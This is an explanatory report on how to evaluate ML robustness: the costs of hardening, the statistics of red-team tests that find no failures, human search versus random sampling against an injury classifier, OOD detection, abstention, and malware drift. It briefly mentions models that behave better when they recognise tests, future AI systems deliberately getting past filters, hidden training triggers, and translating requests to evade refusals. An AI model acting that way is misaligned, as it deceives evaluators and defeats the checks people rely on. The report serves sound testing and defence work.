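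Measured effort is an upper bound on the effort an attack requires, since someone may find an easier method later. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power for a related reason. They argue that a defence that can be broken by a cluster of graphics processors running for 24 hours is not secure in the way encryption is, because breaking encryption would take more computing power than anyone has.

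### What hardening costs and when it pays

The main way to harden a model is adversarial training, in which developers train it on data that includes attacked inputs. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the best-known early 2018 model trained this way has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, compared with 73.71% for the current leader. Progress on the leaderboard has stalled. Bunzel found no model on it newer than 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the same leader.

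Hardening usually lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel compared ordinary models with 186 hardened models from four RobustBench lists, which cover three image collections. The hardened models' average clean accuracy was 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points below the best ordinary model's, depending on the list. Part of this gap reflects differences in design. When hardened models were compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, the average gap was 3.5 to 17.5 points. About half of these comparisons used a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one.

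A robust model's loss of accuracy on unaltered photographs can look small, depending on which ordinary model it is compared with. The leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench is only 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary model listed there. But the best ordinary model that Bunzel found is right 99.5% of the time, and the leading robust model makes more than 12 times as many mistakes as that one.

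Whether that is worth paying depends on how often attacks occur. Let q be the probability that an attacker has manipulated a given input. The cost of hardening is the performance lost on unmanipulated inputs, and the benefit is the performance gained on manipulated ones. The Software Engineering Institute shows that hardening pays on average when

benefit > ((1 − q) / q) × cost

which is the same as q > cost / (cost + benefit). Replacing RobustBench's ordinary model with the leader costs 1.10 points of clean accuracy and gains up to 73.71 points under attack. Hardening therefore pays if attackers manipulate more than about 1.5% of inputs. If the alternative is Bunzel's best ordinary model, and attacks reduce it to zero as well, the break-even point is 7.3%. For the certified model it is about 61%, because the certificate comes with a loss of 50 points in clean accuracy.

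These figures treat all mistakes as equally harmful. Even if attackers manipulate only one input in 1,000, the leader is still better than RobustBench's ordinary model when a mistake on a manipulated input is more than about 15 times as harmful as one on an unmanipulated input. The 73.71% is an upper bound, so a stronger attack would raise every break-even point calculated from it.

The probability q is hard to know in advance, so the Software Engineering Institute suggests repeating the calculation over a range of values. If attackers learn that a company left its model unhardened, q could rise above the value that justified that decision.

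### Whether small changes resemble real attacks

Gilmer and colleagues argued that most research on defences against small changes studied "toy games" with no connection to a specific security problem. Under the usual rules, the attacker is given a starting image and can make only changes that are hard to see. Real attackers seldom work under those limits. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that recognises the broadcast, but viewers will put up with obvious cropping or a recording of a television screen. Someone who modifies malware to avoid detection can change the file by any amount as long as it still works. Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers who present such work as security research to name at least one convincing real case that fits their rules.

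Gilmer and colleagues criticised only work that claims to improve security, so the reply that small changes are worth studying for other reasons doesn't answer them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists two motives besides security. One is to test how algorithms behave in the worst case, and the other is to measure progress towards human abilities, since small changes can reduce a model with superhuman accuracy to guessing. Croce and colleagues add practical uses, such as making models easier to interpret.

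The definition of robust accuracy gives a better reply. If an attacker may make any change that keeps a photograph's content recognisable, S(x) includes the small changes and many more, so robust accuracy cannot be higher. The leading CIFAR-10 model fails on at least 26% of photographs when only small changes are allowed, and it would do no better if larger ones were allowed too. Similarly, *Position* (2025) points out that the field has made slow progress even on this simple problem. A poor score on small changes therefore means poor worst-case performance wherever attackers can make those changes.

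A good score against one kind of change is much weaker evidence of robustness to other kinds. Croce and colleagues tested three hardened models on photographs with heavy artificial fog. The hardened models got between 22% and 39% right, while an ordinary model got 74%. Hardening does help on average across many kinds of image damage, however. Chen puts tests against one kind of change on the second of four levels of robustness, below tests that combine several kinds and tests that place no restriction on the attacker.

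S(x) is hard to write down for malware filters and chatbots, because it would have to include every file that does the same harm or every wording of the same request. *Position* argues that security problems with language models are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than the older image problems. Testers can still get upper bounds by attacking these systems. To get a lower bound, they have to narrow S(x), for example to files with extra data added at the end, but an attacker doesn't have to stay within that limit.

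## What a test without failures proves

If testers try hundreds of attacks on a chatbot and none succeeds, the upper bound on its robust accuracy stays at 100%, which rules nothing out. But the result can still show that the model is unlikely to fail more than a certain fraction of the time on inputs like those in the test. That fraction depends on how many inputs the testers tried and how they chose them.

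### The rule of three

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a share p of the requests in some large collection. Testers draw n requests at random, each independently of the others. The chance that they see no failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used test set, contains 520 harmful requests. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests has about a 59% chance of getting through a test of that size without a failure (0.999^520 ≈ 0.594). The same model would give about 1,000 harmful answers for every million such requests.

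Testers can also work backwards from a clean result to the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with it. The usual convention is to find the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 520 requests it gives 0.577%, and the exact answer is 0.574%, or one failure in 174. A model with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing, which is what 95% confidence means here. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.574%, because that probability also depends on what the testers knew beforehand.

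*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) used the rule to warn surgeons about new keyhole operations. None of the published series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. But the upper limit on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the number of patients in the series.

An upper limit is a poor substitute for an estimate. Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that no trial patient had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make a side effect look more common than it is. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn more generally that using upper limits out of caution can backfire in later decisions.

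Suppose model A has no failures on 520 requests and model B has ten on 5,000. The upper limits on their failure rates are 0.57% and 0.34%, so a buyer who compares limits would choose B. But if the buyer starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, the expected rates are 0.19% for A and 0.22% for B, which favors A. Another common assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives 0.10% and 0.21%. Changing the assumption roughly halves the estimate for A but barely changes the one for B, because there is much less evidence about A.

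### When a clean result is strong evidence

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a test result should shift belief between two possibilities. In one, the model is unsafe and fails at rate p. In the other it is safe and fails at a lower rate rp, where r is usually a half. A clean result multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by the likelihood ratio

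Λ₀ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ

Suppose an unsafe model fails on 1 in 1,000 requests and a safe one on 1 in 2,000. In a test of 520 requests, the unsafe model would pass without a failure 59% of the time and the safe one 77% of the time, so the ratio of their pass rates is 0.77. Someone who thought the two equally likely before the test would still put the chance that the model is unsafe at 44% after a pass. If both failure rates were ten times higher, a pass would lower that chance to 7%, because the unsafe model would fail about five times on average and would rarely pass.

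A single failure in n trials multiplies the odds by (1/r) × [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ⁻¹. The table gives both multipliers for 520 requests when the safe model fails half as often as the unsafe one.

| Unsafe model's failure rate | Odds of "unsafe" after a clean result | Odds of "unsafe" after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | × 0.07 | × 0.15 |
| 0.5% | × 0.27 | × 0.54 |
| 0.1% | × 0.77 | × 1.54 |
| 0.01% | × 0.97 | × 1.95 |
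| 0.001% | × 0.997 | × 1.99 |

Kaur emphasises that a test with no failures is stronger evidence than a test with one failure when the unsafe rate is above about 0.13%, and weaker below that. Above about 0.27%, one failure in 520 is also evidence that the model is safe, because an unsafe model would usually have failed more often.

For rarer failures, one failure can at most double the odds, but only because the safe model is assumed to fail half as often. If the safe model failed a tenth as often, one failure at the 0.1% rate would multiply the odds by 6.3, and a clean result would multiply them by 0.63. One reproduced failure nearly settles whether the model can produce a certain output at all, unless the judge made a mistake, but a clean result is very weak evidence that it can't when failures are rare.

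The formula also gives the number of trials a developer needs. To multiply the odds by τ or less, n must be at least

ln τ / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ / (p(1 − r))

τ should depend on how bad each kind of error would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the test, a clean result has to cut the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of 100. Kaur calculates the following sample sizes for different claims, again with r at a half.

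| What a clean result would show | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of "unsafe" cut by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Unsafe model passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds cut by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds cut by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items. That is enough to support every claim in the 1% column, only the weakest in the 0.1% column, and none in the other two.

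Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that one result can shift the odds on a given testing budget. With a limit of 100,000 independent trials, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the unsafe rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. A million trials would lower that boundary to 1.4 in a million. Kaur argues that for failures rarer than the boundary, developers should stop asking for larger test sets and rely on other kinds of evidence.

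### What a failed campaign is worth

Skilled attackers can get much more evidence from each trial. Suppose a red-team campaign, an organised attempt to break a model, succeeds with probability q₁ against an unsafe model and q₀ against a safe one. A campaign that finds nothing then multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

Kaur illustrates this with invented rates. If a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. Random prompts would need about 4,400 clean trials to do the same at an unsafe rate of 0.1%. But if the campaign also breaks 85% of safe models, a failure cuts the odds by only a third, and five failures are weaker evidence than one failure of the first campaign. If it breaks 90% of both, a failure is no evidence. The attack success rate against unsafe models is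 therefore not enough to show how strong the evidence from a failed attack is.

Testers can measure q₁ by running the campaign against a model known to have the weakness. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their campaigns succeed against them. The measured q₁ would also overstate the campaign's chance of success against a model that recognises tests and behaves better in them. Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires a model already known to be safe. The adaptive attacks that Nasr and colleagues used broke most of 12 defences, but none of those defences was proven, so the results don't show how often such attacks succeed against a safe model.

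An expert who sends 100 messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial, not 100 independent ones. A second trial has to start over with a different operator, or a different random seed if the attack is automated, and carry nothing over from the first.

### Similar prompts and small differences

Prompts in a fixed test set are often not independent either. Developers commonly write many of them from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version is likely to refuse the others. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the statistician Leslie Kish:

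design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of prompts in each group, and ρ is the correlation within groups, which is the share of total variation that comes from differences between groups. If 520 prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4 and the effective sample size is about 153.

The correction is only approximate for a test without failures. For this example, a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from group to group, gives an upper limit of about 1.2%, while applying the rule of three to 153 prompts gives 2%. Both are well above 0.57%. Under the beta-binomial model, a chatbot that fails once in 1,000 requests passes about 77% of the time instead of 59%.

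Repeating the same prompts has a similar effect. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when chatbots name individual people, collected 2,400 answers by running 120 prompts 20 times each. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the full set gave only about as much information as 407 independent answers.

Correcting for this is difficult when there are few groups. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that sets of test problems often come from only two to ten sources, and that standard corrections then understate the error. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several ways of calculating confidence intervals for grouped questions. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups produced intervals that contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size tested.

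Published results often omit the information readers need to make any correction. Kaur cites a document on Anthropic's Claude 2 that reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Treating the prompts as independent puts the failure rate between 0.33% and 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the document did not give the number of harmful responses. Readers cannot work out the failure rate per response, which is what matters to users. In nine such documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of failures and trials, and none with the correlation between trials.

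Comparing two models' failure rates usually takes more trials than setting an upper bound on one model's rate. Suppose one chatbot fails on 1% of requests and another on 0.5%. On 520 requests each, they would fail about five and three times on average, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide. In Kaur's simulations, the chance of detecting the improvement was 22.6%. Raising it to 80% would take about 3,700 requests per model with a test for improvement only, or 4,700 with a test for a difference in either direction. Giving both models the same prompts can reduce these numbers if the models tend to fail on the same prompts.

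### Sampling and searching

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the same model with both random sampling and deliberate search. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that added one sentence to fan-fiction stories, and a classifier that was supposed to block any sentence in which someone got hurt. The researchers set the classifier's threshold so strictly that it also blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences.

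For the random test, people labelled 100,033 story excerpts with continuations by the program. They found 2,447 injuries, two of which the classifier had missed. Ziegler and colleagues estimated that about 0.003% of the filtered output would contain an injury, with a 95% interval from zero to 0.007%. A tester would therefore have to examine roughly 30,000 random examples to find one failure, which would take more than 80 hours at ten seconds each.

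Hired workers found failures far faster by rewriting passages that contained an injury until the classifier let them through. Each success took 20 minutes on average, or 13 with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. After the researchers retrained the classifier on about 19,000 examples from earlier attacks, the times rose to 44 and 26 minutes. The random test could not detect this improvement, because every version of the classifier missed either two or three of the 2,447 injuries. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that random sampling is a very expensive way to measure such reliable classifiers.

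One objection is that the 30,000 random examples and the workers' 13 minutes measure different things. The random test estimated how often the program's own output would get an injury past the filter. The workers could write sentences that the program would almost never produce, so their successes are weak evidence about that rate. They also started from passages with injuries, while only 2.4% of the random examples had one. The classifier missed about one in 1,200 injuries. Many of the workers' examples were also borderline, such as a line of dialogue implying that somebody's brother was already dead.

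The objection is right that finding a failure after 13 minutes of searching does not make the 0.003% failure rate wrong, and a company worried about accidents should use the random test. But when an attacker can choose the text that reaches the filter, the search is closer to the real threat. Ziegler and colleagues allowed unlikely sentences partly because they expected that future AI systems might deliberately try to get around filters. In the final attack test, the workers also had to beat the same strict threshold the filter used. The search times are only upper bounds on the effort an attack takes. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they found clearer injuries than the workers had, partly because they searched differently.

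Newer methods try to keep the efficiency of searching while also estimating the failure rate. One approach breaks a rare failure into less rare steps. If one output in ten reaches the first danger level, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on for six levels, the failure rate is one in a million. Testers can estimate each step from far fewer samples than they would need to estimate the whole rate directly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses this idea for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead direct more of the sampling to partly written answers that seem to be heading for a failure, while still estimating how likely the failure is.

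A request that a model refuses once may still have a small probability of getting a harmful answer the next time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this probability for each test request, look at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of requests increases, and extend the trend. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The forecasts rely on the ten highest probabilities in the test, so an unlucky selection of requests can make them inaccurate.

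### Inputs the test did not cover

All these estimates of failure rates apply only to inputs from the same source as the test inputs, and an attacker can use inputs from elsewhere. A chatbot might refuse every harmful request in English but answer the same requests in another language. It would pass an English test of any size, but an attacker could still get answers by translating the requests. A hidden trigger planted in training could have the same effect.

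A test without failures can put an upper limit on the failure rate under attack only with an assumption about how attack inputs relate to test inputs. Suppose no input is more than K times as common among attacks as in the test source. The failure rate under attack is then at most K times the failure rate on the test source. If K is 10, the limit of 0.57% from 520 trials without failures becomes 5.7%. But an attacker who finds one request that works can send only that request. If the test source produces that request once in a million draws, K is a million, and the limit is far above 100%.

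Jones and colleagues assume the simplest link between testing and use, that requests in both come from the same distribution, and their misuse forecasts cover attackers who don't adapt. Kaur compared two sets of harmful test requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. By two measures of text similarity, the test requests were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. But most people who write to chatbots aren't attacking them, so the test requests might still resemble real attacks. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing test sets. Such a collection would show what attackers had already tried, but an adaptive attacker could still try something else.

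## Handling unknown data

A deployed model will receive inputs unlike any it was tested on, whether or not an attacker designed them. These inputs can be unknown in four ways.

| Unknown input | Example | What a good model does |
|---|---|---|
| Known class that has drifted | A new version of ransomware that a malware filter already catches | Decides correctly |
| New class | The first files of a new malware family, sent to a tool that names families | Abstains |
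| Input outside the task | A holiday photograph, sent to a filter for programs | Raises an alarm |
| Unforeseen type of attack | Known ransomware, hidden by a method the developers never considered | Decides correctly, or abstains if it can't |

Whether a new malware family counts as drift or as a new class depends on the model's labels. A filter that sorts files into malicious and harmless already has a correct label for the new family, but a tool that names the family has none, so any name it gives will be wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) uses "covariate shift" for changes that don't change the correct label and "semantic shift" for the arrival of new classes.

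Abstention passes a single case to a person or another check. An alarm also warns the operator that something may be wrong with the traffic. For example, if photographs arrive at a filter meant for programs, a connection could be broken or someone could be probing for weaknesses.

### Testing in time order

The usual random split into training and test data makes drift easy to miss. Malware comes in families of closely related files, so a random split puts relatives of most test files into the training set. But when the model is in use, it also has to handle new families that appeared after training.

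Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, set three rules for a realistic test:

- Every training file is older than every test file. Breaking this rule is also a fault in the developers' workflow.
- The malicious and harmless files in each test period come from the same dates. Otherwise a model can score well by telling old files from new ones.
- The share of malware in the test set matches the share in real traffic.

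They applied the rules to 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They measured performance with F1, which is 2PR/(P + R) for precision P and true positive rate R, and ranges from 0 to 1. With random splits, the well-known detectors Drebin and MaMaDroid scored 0.91 and 0.83. When they trained both on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. The third rule mattered just as much. A version of Drebin trained on 90% malware scored 0.94 when 90% of the later test apps were malicious, and 0.45 when 10% were.

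*TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, used 259,230 apps and four test years. Drebin's score fell from 0.85 to 0.47, and that of DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features, fell from 0.84 to 0.36. Drift may not explain all of these drops, because the time-ordered models were also trained on fewer apps.

To compare detectors over time, Pendlebury and colleagues average the monthly scores as an area under time:

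AUT = (1/(N − 1)) Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)]/2, for k from 1 to N − 1

where f(k) is the score in month k and N is the number of months. A detector with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 has an AUT of 0.6, the same as one that stays at 0.6 throughout, so a buyer should also look at the trend.

The length of the test can change which detector looks better. Over two years, DeepDrebin had an AUT of 0.64 and Drebin 0.58, although Drebin did better in the first few months. Over the four years in the later study, Drebin had the higher F1.

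### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A model needs to recognise inputs from new classes or outside its task as unfamiliar. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how unfamiliar each input looks and flags those that score above a threshold. Testers run the detector on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

The most common measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) uses. It is the chance that a detector gives a random unfamiliar input a higher score than a random familiar one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 50%.

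Another measure is the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95% (FPR95), which researchers define in two ways. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) defines it as the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags when its threshold is set to flag 95% of unfamiliar ones. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) defines it as the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

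The two definitions can give very different results. Suppose a test has 100 familiar and 100 unfamiliar inputs. Of the unfamiliar inputs, 80 score above every familiar input and the other 20 score below them all. The AUROC is 80%. A threshold low enough to catch 95 unfamiliar inputs also flags every familiar one, so FPR95 is 100%. But a threshold that accepts 95 familiar inputs also accepts 20 unfamiliar ones, so under the other definition FPR95 is 20%.

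*What Information Matters?* (2026) warns that AUROC can look too good when unfamiliar inputs are rare, just as it can when attacks are rare.

OOD measures also don't measure whether the model classifies familiar inputs correctly. Open-set recognition requires the model to assign each familiar input to its class and reject inputs from classes it has never seen. Suppose a tool that identifies malware families receives 1,000 files from known families and 100 from new ones. It accepts 950 of the files from known families, naming 855 correctly, and rejects 80 of the files from new families. It is right on 85.5% of files from known families and 80% of files from new ones. An OOD measure would count the 95 misnamed files as successes because the tool correctly treated them as familiar.

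Models that locate objects in pictures can also fail by overlooking an unfamiliar object completely. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that AUROC and FPR95 don't measure this, and recommends open-set metrics that count overlooked objects.

Li and colleagues argue that the most popular OOD detectors do not measure whether an input came from a different source than the training data. These detectors rely on a classifier trained only on familiar classes. Some measure how far an input's internal representation is from those of the training examples, and others measure how unsure the classifier is about the label. But the classifier can be unsure about a familiar input that is ambiguous and confident about an unfamiliar one.

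In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to learn what distinguishes cats from dogs, and its representations of the two overlapped. A distance-based detector had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance.

Choosing better features helps detect unfamiliar inputs only if developers know what those inputs will look like. Li and colleagues tested four networks trained on a large image collection. Keeping only the features that best separated familiar from unfamiliar pictures raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed examples of the unfamiliar pictures to find those features, and features that helped with one set of pictures made detection worse on others. Developers are even less likely to have the right examples when an attacker chooses the inputs.

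### When a model should abstain

A model can also abstain on familiar inputs when it is likely to be wrong. This requires a confidence score that ranks its correct answers above its mistakes. The operator sets a threshold, and the model decides only the cases that score above it. Coverage is the share of cases the model decides, and selective risk is the share of those decisions that are wrong. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage.

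To summarise the curve, testers sort n cases from most to least confident and average the risk over every possible cut-off:

AURC = (1/n) Σ (mistakes among the j most confident cases)/j, for j from 1 to n

AURC stands for area under the risk-coverage curve. Even an ideal ranking, with every mistake at the bottom, has some area under its curve, so testers often subtract that area and report the excess, or E-AURC.

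Suppose a model makes two mistakes in ten cases, and we rank the cases from most to least confident. A good confidence score puts the mistakes eighth and tenth, while a bad one puts them first and fifth.

| Cases decided | Risk, ideal ranking | Risk, good ranking | Risk, bad ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 40% |
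| 6 | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| 7 | 0% | 0% | 28.6% |
| 8 | 0% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 9 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| 10 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| **Average (AURC)** | 3.11% | 4.36% | 37.75% |
| **Excess (E-AURC)** | 0 | 1.25 | 34.63 |

The model is 80% accurate with either ranking, making two mistakes in ten cases. If a person takes over the three least confident cases, the good ranking leaves no mistakes among the other seven, and the bad one leaves both.

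Excess area still depends partly on accuracy. A random ranking has an expected excess of 16.9 points when the model makes two mistakes in ten, but 9 when it makes one. A lower excess area can therefore come from a more accurate model rather than a better ranking.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, also object that AURC gives too much weight to confident mistakes. In the ten-case example, a mistake in first place adds 29 times as much to the area as one in last place. They propose dividing the accepted mistakes by all cases instead of by the accepted ones, so that a mistake's weight falls evenly from 10 in first place to 1 in last. By this measure, the bad ranking's excess is 13 times that of the good one, compared with about 28 times under AURC. The change substantially altered how the methods ranked on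 five of six datasets.

The heavier weight is partly justified in an adversarial setting, because confident mistakes are the ones that get past a threshold and the ones an attacker would look for. The alternative is easier to interpret, because it gives the average risk that a case leads to an undetected mistake.

### Thirty months of new malware

*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) applies these ideas to drifting malware. Its framework, AURORA, measures how well a classifier's confidence ranks its mistakes below its correct predictions, and how that ranking, the F1 score and the reviewers' workload change over time.

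The main dataset, Hypercube, has 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024, with about nine harmless apps for each malicious one. The researchers trained each classifier on apps from 2021, then ran it on the apps from each later month in order. Each month, after the classifier had labelled the new apps, they updated it using correct labels for a fixed number of them (50, 100, 200 or 400), usually those it classified with the least confidence. They used the first half of 2022 to set the abstention thresholds, and the results cover the 30 months from July 2022.

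Herzog and colleagues tested 16 combinations of classifier and confidence score, each in five runs. The table shows eight of these combinations at 400 labels a month. "Mistakes caught" is the share of the classifier's mistakes in a month that are among the 400 apps it was least confident about. Picking 400 apps at random would catch 11.7%.

| Classifier and confidence score | F1 | Excess area (×100) | Mistakes caught | Change in F1 from abstaining (points) | F1 trend (points a month) |
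|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD | 43.5% | 5.41 | 30.6% | +0.1 | −0.93 |
| DeepDrebin | 38.5% | 4.53 | 30.3% | −7.4 | −1.23 |
| DeepDrebin with Transcendent (CCE) | 38.4% | 4.70 | 26.7% | +7.0 | −1.33 |
| HCC, probability of chosen label | 39.1% | 5.36 | 27.4% | −13.3 | −1.04 |
| HCC, comparison with similar apps | 39.1% | 7.12 | 17.2% | +4.1 | −1.04 |
| CADE, probability of chosen label | 38.3% | 7.04 | 21.4% | −35.5 | −0.81 |
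| CADE, distance from known classes | 38.3% | 8.20 | 18.0% | +4.2 | −0.81 |
| SecSVM | 26.8% | 5.61 | 27.4% | −4.3 | −1.61 |

**Detection and ranking.** DRMD had the highest F1 at every budget, but the best ranking, measured by lowest excess area, always came from DeepDrebin, either alone or with Transcendent. Transcendent is an add-on that compares each new app with labelled examples. DRMD mislabelled 13% of the 1% of apps it was most confident about, compared with a typical error rate of 8.1% across all apps. Fewer than a third of each method's mistakes were among the 400 apps it was least sure about.

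To test abstention, the researchers set each month's threshold so that it would have referred an average of 400 apps a month to reviewers over the previous six months. They then calculated F1 on the apps the classifier still decided. F1 fell for nine of the 16 combinations, and for ten at each lower budget.

Abstention can lower F1 even when it removes many mistakes. Suppose a filter checks 1,000 apps, catches 40 malicious ones, misses 60 and raises 40 false alarms. Its F1 is 44.4%. It then abstains on 40 of these apps: 20 of the malicious ones it caught, 10 it missed and 10 false alarms. The error rate on the remaining apps falls from 10% to 8.3%, but F1 drops to 33.3% because abstention removed half the correct detections.

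The fall in F1 doesn't necessarily mean that abstention makes the whole system worse. If reviewers classified all 40 referred apps correctly, the filter and reviewers together would have an F1 of 55.6%. Herzog and colleagues note that F1 on the accepted apps does not measure the result after review.

The choice of confidence score had a large effect. Both HCC rows come from the same classifier with the same labels, yet one score lowered F1 by 13.3 points and the other raised it by 4.1. The score that raised F1 had the worse ranking, so excess area did not predict which one would help. CADE lost 35.5 points partly because its threshold transferred badly from month to month. CADE referred 23.6% of apps, about twice the target.

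F1 fell over the 30 months for every combination, at every budget and in every run. The trends in the table are median slopes between pairs of months. If steady, they would add up to a loss of 23 to 47 points between the first month and the last. More labels raised F1 (DRMD averaged 33.1% with 50 labels a month and 43.5% with 400) but did not stop the decline. The confidence ranking also got worse for 13 of the 16 combinations. With the comparison score, HCC's chance of rating a mistake as less certain than a correct label fell from 62% in the first six months to 48% in the last six, slightly worse than random ranking.

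These results do not all hold on older data. Herzog and colleagues ran five of the methods on three earlier Android datasets. On two of them, the method with the best F1 sometimes or always had the best ranking too. F1 hardly changed over time on one dataset, rose for most methods on another, and fell only slightly for most on the third. The best scores at 400 labels were also far higher, between 84.5% and 92.9%. Hypercube's harmless and malicious apps all come from a single market, unlike those in earlier benchmarks, which may explain part of the gap. F1 can also stay steady or rise while the ranking gets worse. On one older dataset with 50 labels a month, DeepDrebin's F1 rose while its chance of ranking a mistake below a correct label fell from 76% to 46%.

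The study covers natural drift, which includes changes that malware writers make over time, but no one attacked these particular classifiers or their confidence scores. The results also assume that reviewers label every app correctly and immediately.

### Attacks that nobody foresaw

Testers can't include a truly unforeseen attack in a test, but they can keep some attacks from the developers. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, define an unforeseen attack as one that is unknown to the defence's designer and leaves the correct label unchanged. Their measure compares a model with others whose developers knew about the attack. For an attack A at six strengths,

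UAR(A) = 100 × Σ (model's accuracy) / Σ (best accuracy of models trained against A)

Unforeseen attack robustness (UAR) compares a model's accuracies under an attack A with those of models trained against A. If the model's accuracies add up to 210% and those of the models trained against A add up to 420%, its UAR is 50. A score near 100 means the model does about as well as if its developers had known about the attack.

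The researchers tested models on photographs from 100 classes. They adversarially trained some of the models against small changes to every colour value, then calculated the average UAR for six other attacks, including image warping and artificial fog and snow.

| Largest change in training (colour steps) | Clean accuracy | UAR, attack used in training | Average UAR, six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
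| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Some hardening helped against all the attacks on average. With hardening beyond 8 colour steps, the models got worse at handling the other attacks, though their scores on the familiar one stayed high.

Training against two attacks together gave a best average of 50.9, barely better than the 50.7 from training against the more useful one alone. A method called AugMix, which trains on mixtures of randomly altered pictures, raised the average from 13.2 to 23.2 without lowering clean accuracy. But its UAR was 38.8 against warped images and only 1.8 against an attack based on JPEG compression, so an attacker would prefer the JPEG attack.

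The six attacks also stop being unforeseen once developers train on them, so Kang and colleagues ask developers not to. A model that does well on all six could still fail against a different attack. *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) notes that researchers have little theory to predict which unforeseen attacks a defence will withstand.

### Whether improving one measure improves the others

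A buyer could run far fewer tests if a model that did well on one of these measures usually did well on the rest. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) examined whether this holds for more than 500 image classifiers that identify animals, land use or cancer. The Stanford study, done with funding from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), scored each classifier on ordinary accuracy, accuracy on shifted data, robustness to attack, detection of unfamiliar inputs, and calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

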